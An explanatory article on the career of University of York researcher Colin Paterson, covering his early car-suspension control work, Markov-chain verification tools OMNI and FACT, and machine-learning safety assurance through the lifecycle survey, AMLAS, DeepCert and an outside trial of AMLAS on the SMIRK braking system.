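# Colin Paterson: career and work of a safety assurance researcher at the University of York

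## Who is Colin Paterson, and what did he do before he came to York?

Colin Paterson is a computer scientist at the University of York in England who studies how engineers can justify confidence in machine learning when a failure could hurt people. He is known mainly for two joint publications. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys the ways of showing that machine learning is safe enough for its purpose, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives a step-by-step method for doing so. He came to the subject late, having worked as an insurance programmer, a control engineer, a software consultant and a schoolteacher before he started at York in 2014.

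### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is fit and safe for its intended use. Ashmore and colleagues use the word for the activity of generating evidence, while *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, uses it for the result, "justified confidence in a property". The difference rarely causes trouble, because the evidence justifies the confidence.

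Assurance gives confidence that harm is unlikely, but it is not a guarantee, according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence research agency where Ashmore worked. The evidence needed grows with the risk, which depends on how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, how many copies of the system will run, and for how long. A transatlantic airliner therefore needs much more evidence than a few machines that run briefly and can do little damage. The guide also advises engineers to look for evidence against their own system by trying to make it misbehave, since finding none probably means they have not looked hard enough.

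Test results need explanation, so engineers arrange them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument is shaped like a tree. The top claim might be that a car's sign-reading component meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive. The engineers divide this into smaller claims, such as one about how they developed the component and another about how it behaves once it is in the car, until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can settle each one. They also record their assumptions and the conditions the case is meant to cover. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only under those conditions, so a case for motorway driving does not support using the same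 car in a city centre. Standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

This procedure relies on a written specification, which is a problem for machine learning. In conventional software, someone writes down what the program must do, first broadly and then in detail, and testers check the program against that text. But nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in every light, at every angle and behind every overhanging branch, so developers instead collect photographs, label them, and have a training algorithm find the pattern.

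Paterson and colleagues give the formal version. The training set is a list of pairs,

$$T = (x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots, (x_n, y_n),$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its label. The developers assume that some function $f$ takes every image to its correct label, but they do not know $f$. Training gives them another function, $h$, which ought to approximate it. The data set has taken over the job of the specification, and it does that job only in part, since it fixes the right answer for $n$ images and for no others. A single frame from a high-definition colour camera holds over six million numbers, so testers can try only a sliver of the possible inputs. What they most need to know is how $h$ behaves on images that nobody collected.

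The same paper describes several ways the road-sign reader can fail. It may miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It may recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place. If the sign applies only to traffic leaving the motorway, and the car brakes hard on the main carriageway, the driver behind may hit it. Or the reader may confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. How much harm follows depends on the road, the rest of the car and what other information the car has. It follows, as Paterson (2024) told an audience in Leeds in *That can't be right?*, that safety is a matter of whole systems and nobody can call a learned algorithm safe in itself.

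How much of the older practice still applies is debatable. Paterson and colleagues, in introducing a replacement, make the strong claim that the established methods for assuring software do not apply to machine-learned components. Dstl makes the milder claim that requirements lead less precisely to the details of the design, and that the pieces of evidence fit together less well, than they do for a conventional system. Dstl's account seems closer to what the York researchers did. They kept the safety case and the hazard analysis that comes before it. Their new work covered the steps between the two, in which a team gathers data, trains a model and tests it.

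### Car suspension and electric motors, 1983 to 1996

The fullest account of Paterson's early career is a slide titled "My journey" in the Leeds talk. In 1983 he became a programmer at a large insurance company. In 1987 he moved to Coventry University, where he took a bachelor's degree in engineering and then a doctorate in control systems engineering. He did the doctorate in collaboration with Jaguar Cars, according to his University of York homepage. He then held a temporary lectureship and a first research post, at Leicester, until 1996.

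Control engineering is the design of rules by which a machine measures and corrects its own behaviour. A thermostat is a simple example. Paterson's early papers mostly concern a harder one, car suspension. Ordinary suspension uses a spring and a damper, whose stiffness the manufacturer sets once. Active suspension adds a powered actuator and a computer that adjusts the actuator's force many times a second.

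Paterson's *Publications* page at the University of York lists five suspension papers between 1991 and 1994, all with the same three co-authors, Burnham, James and Williams. Two from 1991 deal with computer control of suspension in general, and one of these compares active with semi-active systems. In *The Effects Of A Restricted Wordlength Micro-controller*, Paterson, Burnham and colleagues (1992) studied a practical problem with cheap processors, which store each number in so few binary digits that they have to round it. The rounding can spoil a control rule that works well on paper. They gave their address as the Control Theory & Applications Centre at Coventry, which supports Paterson's own account of where he was.

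The last of the five is the easiest to explain. A suspension has to keep the passengers comfortable and the tyres in good contact with the road, while it holds up the body and stays within the few centimetres of travel that it has. These aims conflict. A soft setting smooths the ride and loosens the handling, and a stiff one does the reverse, so every design is a compromise, and the best compromise varies with the car and the conditions. Paterson (1994), in *A Fixed Parameter Optimal Controller-Design for an Active Suspension System*, tested a controller that strikes the compromise by a method called generalised minimum variance control. In a simple textbook form, the controller uses a mathematical model of the car to predict some unwanted quantity $y$, such as the movement of the body, a short time $k$ ahead. It then chooses the actuator command $u$ that makes

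$$J = E\left[(P\,y(t+k))^2 + (Q\,u(t))^2\right]$$

as small as possible, where $E$ means the expected value. $P$ and $Q$ are weights that the designer picks. Raising $P$ buys a calmer body at the price of more work for the actuator, and raising $Q$ spares the actuator.

The model behind such a controller describes one particular car, but real cars differ from it because passengers and luggage add mass, tyre stiffness changes with pressure, and springs and dampers age. The 1994 paper therefore reports a sensitivity analysis based on a large luxury saloon (which would fit Jaguar, though the abstract names no maker). The analysis assessed how well the control design performed when the body mass increased and the stiffness of the tyres and the conventional suspension parts varied. It showed that the designer needs to be able to adjust the cost weights, since one setting does not suit every condition.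 However, a simple model of fixed structure was good enough to be practical and to leave room for further gains in ride quality.

The suspension study somewhat resembles Paterson's current work. In a 2024 interview, the University of York's *Meet Dr Colin Paterson*, he described his subject as "the gap between models used in autonomous systems and the real world". The study dealt with a similar gap, since it concerned how far the car could depart from the model before the design stopped working. The resemblance is limited, because the 1994 paper was about ride quality, not accidents, and Paterson spent eighteen years outside university research between his control work and his start at York.

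The one remaining paper from these years, written with Postlethwaite, Walker and Bashagha and published in 1996, probably belongs to the Leicester post. Postlethwaite was later at Leicester, as *H Design for an Induction Motor* (Prempain and Postlethwaite, 2002) gives the university's engineering department as his address. The 1996 paper also concerns a controller for an induction motor, in which the magnetic field of the fixed part induces currents in the turning part without wires. The controller may have to estimate the motor's magnetic state from other measurements, as Prempain and Postlethwaite's later design does. Paterson and his co-authors used H-infinity control, which limits the worst-case amplification of a disturbance at any frequency, whereas the minimum variance control used for the suspension keeps an average small.

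The Coventry thesis has no known catalogue record, so its title and year are unknown. It was most likely about suspension control, given the link with Jaguar and the series of papers. The year is harder to estimate because the slide lists the degree, the doctorate and both posts under a single nine-year period.

### Industry and the classroom, 1996 to 2014

Paterson left university research in 1996 and spent the next fifteen years in industry, beginning in the dot-com boom. The slide lists him as technical director of an IT consultancy and then as self-employed. According to the homepage, he designed and built custom web-based software, along with a suite of products for local government covering governance, risk and compliance (keeping track of what could go wrong in an organisation and whether it follows its rules). He also advised clients on managing and delivering software projects.

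From 2011 to 2014 he taught ICT (information and communication technology) in secondary schools. He returned to academia in 2014, when he began a doctorate in computer science at York with Dstl funding. His homepage mentions neither the teaching nor the insurance job, and the slide is the only source for both. Neither account names the insurer, the consultancy or the schools. The two accounts don't conflict, but both come from Paterson himself, and there are no papers from the years between 1996 and 2014 to check them against.

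### Two doctorates, a namesake and a chatbot

In his own publication list, the six "older publications" end in 1996 and the next entries date from 2015. A reader who did not know about the consultancy and the schools might think someone else wrote the early papers. "His PhD" is also ambiguous, because he has two: the first from Coventry in control engineering, and the second from York in computer science.

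Automatic databases cover a career like this poorly. One online bibliography, headed *Colin Paterson*, lists at least 41 papers from 2011 to 2025 but none of the control papers. Its two earliest entries, from 2011 and 2012, are about inventory systems in which one warehouse sends stock to another. They are probably by someone else with the same name, since neither appears on Paterson's own list and he was moving from self-employment into teaching in those years. The bibliography also dates a book chapter on self-adaptive software to 2013, before he came to York, while his own list dates it to 2018. His list is the better source up to 2022, the year of its latest entries, and the database is useful after that.

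Paterson has joked about the problem. He opened the Leeds talk with a biography of himself generated by Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, in answer to the question of who Colin Paterson at the University of York was. The biography correctly described him as a lecturer in computer science there, with interests including control engineering and probabilistic model checking, a way of computing from a mathematical model how likely a system is to behave as required. But it listed a first degree from Glasgow and a 1997 doctorate in computer science from Edinburgh. It also named him as director of an institute for the governance of innovation, which neither of his own accounts mentions.

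The publications were the most convincing part. Bard listed three, dated 2000, 2004 and 2008, each with a co-author, a real journal, a volume and page numbers. All three fall in the years when Paterson published nothing. One was supposedly a paper on probabilistic model checking in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. Paterson did publish on that kind of analysis in that journal, but only after he came to York.

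On the next slide he marked what was correct and what was not, and noted in the margin that the data was old, that there was a "strange timeline", and that the newest publication was already fifteen years old. The example suited a talk about making decisions in an uncertain world. Because it is a single answer from an early chatbot, chosen for its errors, it isn't evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. Bard's answer was close to the truth in describing him as a technical director, but it dated the job from 2000 to 2021, a period that includes his years as a schoolteacher and the whole of his second doctorate.

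## What did he work on with Radu Calinescu's group?

Radu Calinescu, a computer scientist at York, supervised Paterson's second doctorate and became his most frequent co-author. The University of York lists 23 different papers by Paterson from his years there up to 2022, and Calinescu is an author of 21. These include the machine learning lifecycle survey and AMLAS, but the two first worked on using mathematical models to predict whether a system will be quick, cheap and reliable enough for its job.

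Paterson's Dstl-funded doctoral thesis was *Observation-enhanced verification of operational processes* (2019). Its title page is dated March 2019, but the thesis catalogue lists it as 2018. An operational process is the series of activities an organisation uses to deliver its main product or service, such as dispensing drugs or controlling air traffic. Many organisations now log these activities, and Paterson used the logs to make models of the processes more accurate.

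### Markov chains and probabilistic model checking

A Markov chain describes a system as a set of states, with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. The next move depends only on the present state and not on how the system got there. In one of the thesis's introductory examples, a program can call either of two web services. The first costs 1 unit per call and fails 30% of the time, and the second costs 2 units and fails 10% of the time. If the program picks the first service with probability $p$, a call succeeds with probability

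$$0.7p + 0.9(1-p) = 0.9 - 0.2p$$

and costs $2 - p$ units on average. The designer can then choose $p$ according to how much a failure matters.

Realistic models have more states, and loops between them, so engineers leave the calculation to a program called a probabilistic model checker. They give it the chain and a property written in a formal logic, such as the probability of reaching the state "complete" within two seconds. The checker computes the answer from the chain's equations, whereas simulating many runs and counting the successes would give only an estimate. Paterson mostly used PRISM, an established checker written by other researchers.

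Calinescu's group also uses such checks while a system is running. *Stochastic modeling, analysis and verification of mission-critical software and business processes* (Gerasimou, Mason and colleagues, 2015), which Paterson co-wrote with Calinescu, two Dstl researchers and others, gives the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle with two sensors. For every 100 metres, it must take at least 300 accurate measurements and use at most 400 joules to take them. Higher speed makes the measurements less accurate. The checker calculates both figures for each combination of speed and active sensors, and discards the combinations that break a limit. The vehicle uses the best remaining combination, and repeats the process if a sensor slows down or fails. This makes it a self-adaptive system, one that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.

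### The kettle

The example of the two web services ignores time. To include it, engineers use a continuous-time Markov chain, which has rates of moving between states in place of simple probabilities. Since only the present state matters, the time that the system has already spent in a state cannot affect how much longer it will stay. The exponential distribution is the only continuous one with this property. If an activity takes $m$ seconds on average, the chance that it finishes within $t$ seconds is

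$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/m}.$$

In his Leeds talk, Paterson applied this to a kettle that takes 180 seconds to boil on average. The formula gives $P(10) = 1 - e^{-10/180} \approx 0.05$, so the kettle would boil within ten seconds about one time in twenty, and within one second about six times in a thousand. These probabilities are too high, and so is the nearly 4% chance that the kettle has not boiled after ten minutes. The model matches the average boiling time but uses no other information from the data.

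Engineers use the exponential distribution because it makes the mathematics easy. In 2015, Gerasimou and colleagues still wrote that it "fits well the observed behaviour of many systems". By the time of the thesis, Paterson considered the assumption typically invalid for the activities he was modelling.

The remedy comes from A. K. Erlang's work on telephone systems. The modeller replaces the single state "boiling" with a row of $k$ states, or phases, and the kettle has to pass through all of them. Each phase has the rate $k/180$, so it lasts $180/k$ seconds on average, and its standard deviation is also $180/k$. The averages of the phases add up, and so do their variances:

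$$\text{mean} = k \cdot \frac{180}{k} = 180, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{k \cdot \left(\frac{180}{k}\right)^2} = \frac{180}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Increasing the number of phases from one to a hundred cuts the standard deviation from 180 seconds to 18. With just ten phases, the chance of boiling within ten seconds is below one in a billion. The phases let the model roughly track how long the kettle has been on, though they don't correspond to anything inside it. Because each phase is exponential, ordinary model checkers still work.

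### OMNI

Paterson and Calinescu built this idea into a method and a free software tool called OMNI, short for observation-based Markov chain refinement. They describe it in the journal article *Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems* (Paterson and Calinescu, 2018), where QoS means quality of service. The user supplies an ordinary Markov chain with one state per activity, a log of how long each activity took, and the property to check.

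OMNI first models the delay, which it sets to the shortest time in the log. In the tests, one web service that looked up train arrivals always took at least 45 milliseconds and averaged about 50. Paterson represented the 45 milliseconds as a row of 259 phases, enough to keep the chance of finishing the row in under 90% of that time below 5%.

The tool then subtracts the delay from every time recorded in the log and fits a model to what remains. The model has several parallel rows of phases, with different lengths and speeds, and a probability of entering each row. Unlike a single exponential, this mixture can reproduce a service that runs on one fast and one slow computer, or a help desk where a few requests take weeks.

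All these phases make the model large. For a travel application with seven states, refining everything produced 1,766 states. OMNI therefore looks at the property first and refines only what affects it:

- If an activity never occurs on a path that satisfies the property, OMNI leaves its state alone.
- If it occurs exactly once on every such path, its delay is a fixed amount, which OMNI can take off the time limit without modelling it.
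- If several activities always follow one another, one row of phases can represent their combined delay.

This cut the travel model to 730 states for two of the properties and 367 for the third, with almost the same accuracy.

### How well it predicted

Paterson and Calinescu built the prototype travel application from six real web services. It handled requests from users who wanted to meet a visitor arriving by train and from users who wanted an idea for a day trip. The ordinary chain predicted that the application would answer 41.5% of all requests within one second, but it actually answered 16.4%. For day trips the prediction was 36.3%, but it answered none that quickly. In the logs, the minimum times of the four services that a day trip needs add up to 0.98 seconds, so an answer within one second was almost impossible.

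At two seconds, the chain instead underestimated both success rates. It put them below 80%, so an engineer who needed 80% would have rejected services that were good enough.

The other test used six months of logs, covering 1,410 tickets, from the IT support desk of a federal institute in Rio Grande do Norte, Brazil. Delays hardly mattered there, but a few very slow tickets inflated the averages and made the ordinary chain overestimate how long the rest would take. Paterson measured error as the area between the predicted and actual curves over a range of time limits.

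| Prediction | Error, ordinary chain | Error, OMNI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: all requests | 0.325 | 0.038 | 88% |
| Travel: day trips | 0.402 | 0.042 | 90% |
| Travel: profit per request | 0.377 | 0.059 | 84% |
| IT support: all tickets | 26.31 | 1.39 | 95% |
| IT support: tickets needing no more input from the client | 26.46 | 0.95 | 96% |

The two systems' errors are not comparable, because the travel curves cover a few seconds and the support curves cover 100 working hours. The thesis and the article both give the last reduction as 97%, but the reduction calculated from the thesis's figures is 96.4%.

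A model with this many adjustable parts might fit only the log it was built from, so Paterson built the support model from the first half of the tickets and tested it on the second half. He then repeated the test with 30 random splits, and tested the travel model on separate runs in a similar way. OMNI was more accurate than the ordinary chain in all of these tests. With only a fifth of the support desk's training set, 141 tickets, it still removed about 86% of the error. This is good evidence that OMNI works for these two systems, though both are small and neither is safety-critical.

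### FACT and the support desk

OMNI corrects the timing in a model, but the probabilities of moving between states can also be wrong. Engineers usually estimate them by counting. Of 705 tickets in the Brazilian log, staff sent 24 back to the client for more information, and the clients abandoned 8 of those 24. The model therefore uses probabilities of 24/705 and 8/24. The second is based on far less evidence, but an ordinary model checker treats both as exact.

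FACT, a tool by Calinescu, Paterson and Kenneth Johnson of Auckland University of Technology, takes the counts themselves as input. It implements a theory that Calinescu and others had developed, and connects a graphical interface to components that Johnson had already written. FACT first derives a formula for the property in terms of the unknown probabilities. It then uses the counts to work out a plausible range for each probability, and searches those ranges for the lowest and highest values the formula can take. These values give a confidence interval, which is wide when there are few observations.

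In one example from the thesis, a web application must answer at least 70% of requests without going to its database or file server. The usual single estimate was 69.06%, and based on that an engineer would reject the design. FACT's interval included 70% at every confidence level from 85% to 99%, and Paterson concludes that rejection would be incorrect. "Inconclusive" would be more accurate, since such an interval does not show that the design passes either. With a requirement of 72%, the design failed at 90% confidence but not at 95%, so the verdict can depend on the confidence level the engineer picks.

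Paterson and Calinescu then worked with Carlos Eduardo da Silva and José Diego Saraiva da Silva in Brazil, using FACT to look for unusual behaviour at the same support desk. The Brazilian researchers built the prototype and dealt with the desk's managers. Most organisations grant access by role, so a technician may be allowed to cancel tickets when a client is not, but this doesn't stop a technician from misusing the permission. The team's system builds one model from the tickets involving a particular person and another from all the others. If the person's interval for, say, the number of reopened tickets lies wholly above the other one, the system applies a rule agreed by the managers, such as removing the person's right to open new tickets. Someone with only a few tickets has a wide interval, so the system tends not to act against them.

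In the trial, the managers used the method only for advice, and the team set the confidence levels by hand. Some results held up well, including the identification of two previously unsuspected technicians who opened tickets for clients and then abandoned them. The rule for "lazy" support staff is less convincing. Nine of the sixteen real technicians in the calibration exercise broke it at 99% confidence, although the method assumes that only a small fraction of people behave abnormally. The team had deliberately included known offenders and the busiest staff among the sixteen, but the log for that month covered only 23 support staff, so nine is still a large share.

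### Evacuation planning

A second Dstl project aimed to plan routes for people leaving an area after a natural disaster and the civil unrest that may follow. Paterson, Calinescu, Di Wang and Suresh Manandhar presented it in 2019 at SEAMS, a conference on self-adaptive systems. Calinescu, Cámara and Paterson write in *Socio-Cyber-Physical Systems* that the planner keeps revising its routes as news arrives about aftershocks, roads, and supplies of water, food, medicine and fuel. Some of the news comes from sensors and some from social media posts by people in the area, rather than from an orderly log.

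In the prototype, language-processing software picked out events from Twitter messages and used them to change the probabilities and rewards in a Markov model of the routes. The planner then checked the model again and produced a new plan.

The hard part is turning a message into a probability, such as turning a report of a damaged bridge into the chance that a lorry can still cross it. Paterson told the Leeds audience that the system relied on expert opinion about events that had never happened before, and he left open how to use that opinion when the experts are unsure. Calinescu and colleagues also point out that the logic they used for the requirements cannot easily express how evacuees on the same route affect one another. This matters a good deal because congestion can make the recommended road the wrong one.

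### What the proofs depend on

Paterson names three conditions that OMNI needs. The time one activity takes must not affect the time of another, which rules out cases such as writing a program and then testing it. Behaviour must not change much after the logging ends. The log must also be long enough, because a small one may miss some modes of operation. This last condition would probably cause the most trouble in safety work, where the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. Scale is less of a problem for OMNI, whose models grew only linearly when Paterson enlarged the travel example to 96 activities. FACT is more restricted, because it cannot handle continuous-time chains and finding its formula becomes infeasible for complex models.

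Formal methods can make a bad model more dangerous, because a mathematical result looks certain. Calinescu and colleagues warn of a "false sense of confidence" and list four common causes: using single estimates of probabilities, assuming that times are exponentially distributed, having too few observations, and leaving the model unchanged when its parameters change. FACT addresses the first cause and OMNI the second. FACT also shows when there are too few observations, because its intervals widen, but neither tool deals with changing parameters.

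Paterson used the kettle example to make the same point in a 2024 talk, saying that if a model does not suit its purpose, "you can 'prove' things which are blatantly untrue". The checker's result that a kettle may boil in one second is correct under the exponential assumption. By then he was also applying the point to machine learning, through the assumptions stated in a safety case.

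## What did he contribute to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme?

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a York research programme on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems. Paterson joined it as a postdoctoral researcher around the time he finished his second doctorate. He and his colleagues there wrote the machine learning lifecycle survey and AMLAS.

The programme had a five-year contract from January 2018, with £10 million from the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and about £2 million from the university, according to Kelly's September 2018 slides, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. It was York's response to a review the foundation published in 2016, which found gaps in the assurance and regulation of autonomous machines. Other organisations were to do much of the work through trial projects, such as Volvo's on construction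 machinery and one on medication in a Derby intensive care unit. By the end of 2023 the programme had funded 26 of these projects and published 169 peer-reviewed papers, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, so Paterson's papers are a small part of its output.

Kelly's slides list Paterson in the programme team with Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi, and put Ibrahim Habli and Paterson's former supervisor, Calinescu, among the senior staff. Picardi led two papers with Paterson on argument patterns for machine learning. Hawkins is the first author of AMLAS, and Habli is a co-author of AMLAS and both pattern papers. Rob Ashmore of Dstl was a visiting fellow of the programme when he wrote the lifecycle survey with Calinescu and Paterson, and he later reviewed a draft of AMLAS.

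### The lifecycle survey

Ashmore and colleagues, who contributed equally, surveyed the whole machine learning process, from collecting data to running the finished model. They divided it into four stages and set out the qualities, or "desiderata", that an engineer should want from each. Earlier surveys had each covered one kind of machine learning or one part of the process, such as testing neural networks.

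| Stage | What it produces | Qualities wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Data for training and verification | Relevant, complete, balanced, accurate |
| Model learning | A trained model | Performant, robust, reusable, interpretable |
| Model verification | Evidence that the model meets its requirements | Comprehensive, contextually relevant, comprehensible |
| Model deployment | A working system that contains the model | Fit for purpose, tolerated, adaptable |

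"Tolerated" means the rest of the system can handle the model's mistakes. The stages form a loop because, if a model fails verification, the team goes back to retrain it or collect more data.

In data management, the relevance of data depends on where the system will be used. Photographs of German road signs are not relevant to a car that will drive on British roads. Data can also become irrelevant through leakage, when they contain clues that will be missing in real use. For example, patients whom doctors have already diagnosed may have distinctive ID numbers, and a model can learn to recognise those numbers instead of the disease.

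Completeness is harder to check. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel, can take

$$256^{256 \times 256} = 256^{65536} \approx 10^{157826}$$

different forms, and almost all of them are noise that no camera would record. Ashmore and colleagues therefore pick out three smaller sets of inputs: those the model should expect in normal use, those it may receive when another part of the system fails, and those an attacker may construct. A fly on the camera lens belongs to normal use, and a cracked lens is a failure. The team needs examples of all three.

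Balance can partly be checked by counting the examples in each class. But even if a data set includes plenty of people, most of them may be aged 20 to 40, and it is difficult to know how that will affect the model. Accuracy applies to both sensors and labels. For instance, two people labelling the same photograph may disagree on whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

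The survey lists the available methods for each quality and the problems they leave unsolved. Eleven of these problems concern data management, and ten of those have little to do with the learning itself. They include finding malicious entries hidden in a data set and showing that simulated data resemble the real world. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected accuracy because so many use the same ready-made data sets.

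*ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey in 2021, although Paterson's University of York publication list still gives only the 2019 preprint. In his 2024 interview with the university, he called the survey "the piece of published work I'm proudest of" and said much later work had built on it.

### From argument patterns to AMLAS

The survey covered how to produce evidence, but not how to arrange it in a safety case. Picardi led the work on that problem. A safety argument pattern is a reusable template for part of a safety case, which engineers fill in with the claims and evidence for their own system. *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning in Medical Diagnosis* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019), with Paterson as third author, provided one for diagnostic systems. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi,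 Paterson and colleagues, 2020) broadened the approach and added a process for producing the evidence, because a template does not specify what evidence a team needs or how to get it. These patterns later developed into AMLAS, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), in which a Swedish team applied AMLAS to a braking system.

Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS in February 2021, with Paterson as the second of six authors. They kept the four lifecycle stages and added two before them, in which the team works out what the model must do for the whole system to be safe. At the end of each stage the team fills in a pattern, and the six patterns together make up the safety case for the component. Several of the examples concern a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and their requirements come from a 2020 paper that Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch wrote with Hawkins,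 Picardi, Paterson and others.

Scoping begins after the car's ordinary hazard analysis has established that missing a pedestrian is dangerous. The team then requires that, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the camera component identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions. This requirement does not mention machine learning. If another part of the car can also detect people, the team may set a less demanding requirement for the camera.

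The team must define "correct position" in its requirements before it can test a model against them. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. If a pedestrian fills 40 by 100 pixels, the box may be at most 44 by 110. A detector that drew no boxes would satisfy this rule, so the team also requires the detector to place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. These numbers are illustrations, and Hawkins and colleagues do not derive 0.93 from an acceptable rate of accidents. A real team would have to justify its figure, usually through expert review or simulation.

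**Data.** The team turns these requirements into requirements for the data, for example that labels record the part of each pedestrian closest to the road. If an existing collection of crossing videos has a good range of poses but few types of crossing, the team has to explain why it is still suitable. Some gaps are unavoidable. In a road-sign example, 43 signs, 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. The team looks for the missing ones and argues why they do not matter. It also keeps a separate verification set, chosen to make the model fail, and hides it from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the model only for the images that fail and leave the underlying fault.

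**Learning.** The developers train several candidate models, test them on data they did not use for training, and keep a log of their decisions. If a model does badly in bright sunlight, they may go back and collect more sunny images.

**Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers then check every requirement at least once, by testing on the hidden data or by mathematical proof. Anyone who uses a proof has to explain why the proven property fairly represents the original requirement.

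**Deployment.** Finally, the team puts the model in the car and checks the assumptions behind the earlier evidence. If the model is only for daylight, the car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. The car can also compensate for mistakes by taking a majority vote over several video frames. Suppose the model is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent. A vote over five frames is then right with probability

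$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.8^i\, 0.2^{5-i} \approx 0.94.$$

A van that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next, so real errors are not independent. Voting is therefore likely to help less than it would with independent errors, which is one reason to test the whole system as well as the model.

### Road signs in haze

A common way to verify an image classifier is to prove that its answer stays the same if each pixel changes by less than some tiny amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this tells an engineer little about how the classifier will do in rain. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, measured something closer to what engineers need. Paterson was first author, with Calinescu and researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Their tool adds haze, blur or a change of contrast to an image, and finds the level at which the classifier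 goes wrong. For haze of colour $C$, it replaces each pixel $x$ with

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C,$$

where $\epsilon$ runs from 0 (a clear image) to 1 (a single solid colour).

The team trained six neural networks on small photographs of seven German speed-limit signs. The best two scored 98.8% and 98.4% on clear images. The 98.8% network also did better in haze until the haze level $\epsilon$ reached about 0.7, but the 98.4% network did better in thicker haze and under changes of contrast. An engineer who chose by the score on clear images could therefore pick the wrong network for the conditions. Signs with one speed limit looked almost immune to haze, but only because both networks assigned a completely hazed-out image to that limit.

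The usual pixel measure of robustness could also be misleading. For one sign, the second of two small networks scored three times as high as the first on this measure (0.006 against 0.002), but the first withstood more haze (0.623 against 0.525).

These haze levels come from testing, which can miss failures between the levels it tries. Paterson and colleagues therefore also used Marabou, a program that can prove that no amount of haze below a given level changes the network's answer. On 30 sign images, the proofs and the tests gave the same limits. On a second data set, of animals and vehicles, the limits differed for one picture of a truck. The network classified it as a car at $\epsilon = 0.0723$, correctly as a truck again by 0.18, and as a bird at 0.365. The test started at 0.5 and found an error, then found none at 0.25, so it didn't try lower levels. It reported 0.365 as the limit,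 about five times too high.

This shows why proof can be worth the effort, but the proofs covered only haze and the smallest networks. Those networks scored 82% and 85% on the signs and less than 50% on the animals and vehicles. The larger networks, which someone might want to use, were only tested.

### An outside trial: SMIRK

Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS independent of its authors. They built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians on rural roads and exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera shows a pedestrian there. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects anything too unlike the training images, so the car does not brake for harmless objects. The team produced all 34 items that AMLAS requires, including descriptions,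 data sets, test results and completed arguments, and reused the 93% accuracy figure.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians it always braked as soon as it should have, and it hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the person 20 metres away or less. The results on the hidden verification images are more complicated. Within 80 metres, these contained 152,186 pedestrians:

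| | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |

SMIRK met its limit on false detections only with the cage, which also made it miss fourteen times as many pedestrians. Its other requirements still allowed this. Over all distances, the number of men missed rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number of women missed rose only from 74 to 87. SMIRK could still pass its accuracy requirement because that requirement covers all pedestrians together. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi had warned in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) that high overall accuracy can hide poor performance on part of a class.

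The Swedish team found that even this very limited system needed a large safety case, and that AMLAS left many details for them to work out. Some of their other difficulties were:

- **Simulated data.** Nothing appears in a simulator unless someone puts it there, so the network saw few kinds of object that were not pedestrians.
- **Confusing measures.** If the network finds a real pedestrian but draws a badly fitting box, the standard method counts a false detection. Team members needed training to understand this.
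- **Choosing a model.** The formula that ranks candidate models contains decisions about what matters most, and the whole team had to agree on it.
- **Liability.** The companies involved were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal responsibility. The team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and accepted that this weakened the study.

The trial is good evidence that engineers outside York can follow AMLAS from beginning to end, though its authors gave the team a workshop. It provides little evidence that AMLAS makes systems safer, because it didn't use a real car or compare the team with one using another method.

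### Limits and later additions

Hawkins and colleagues limited AMLAS to a single machine-learned component and wrote it mainly for offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it is deployed. They expected parts of it, especially those on requirements and data, to help with reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.

AMLAS also takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. If the hazard analysis missed a danger, the team could follow every step and still miss it. Some branches of the argument are unfinished, including the one on whether the test equipment is similar enough to the real system. The authors published the first version before trying the full process in their planned case studies.

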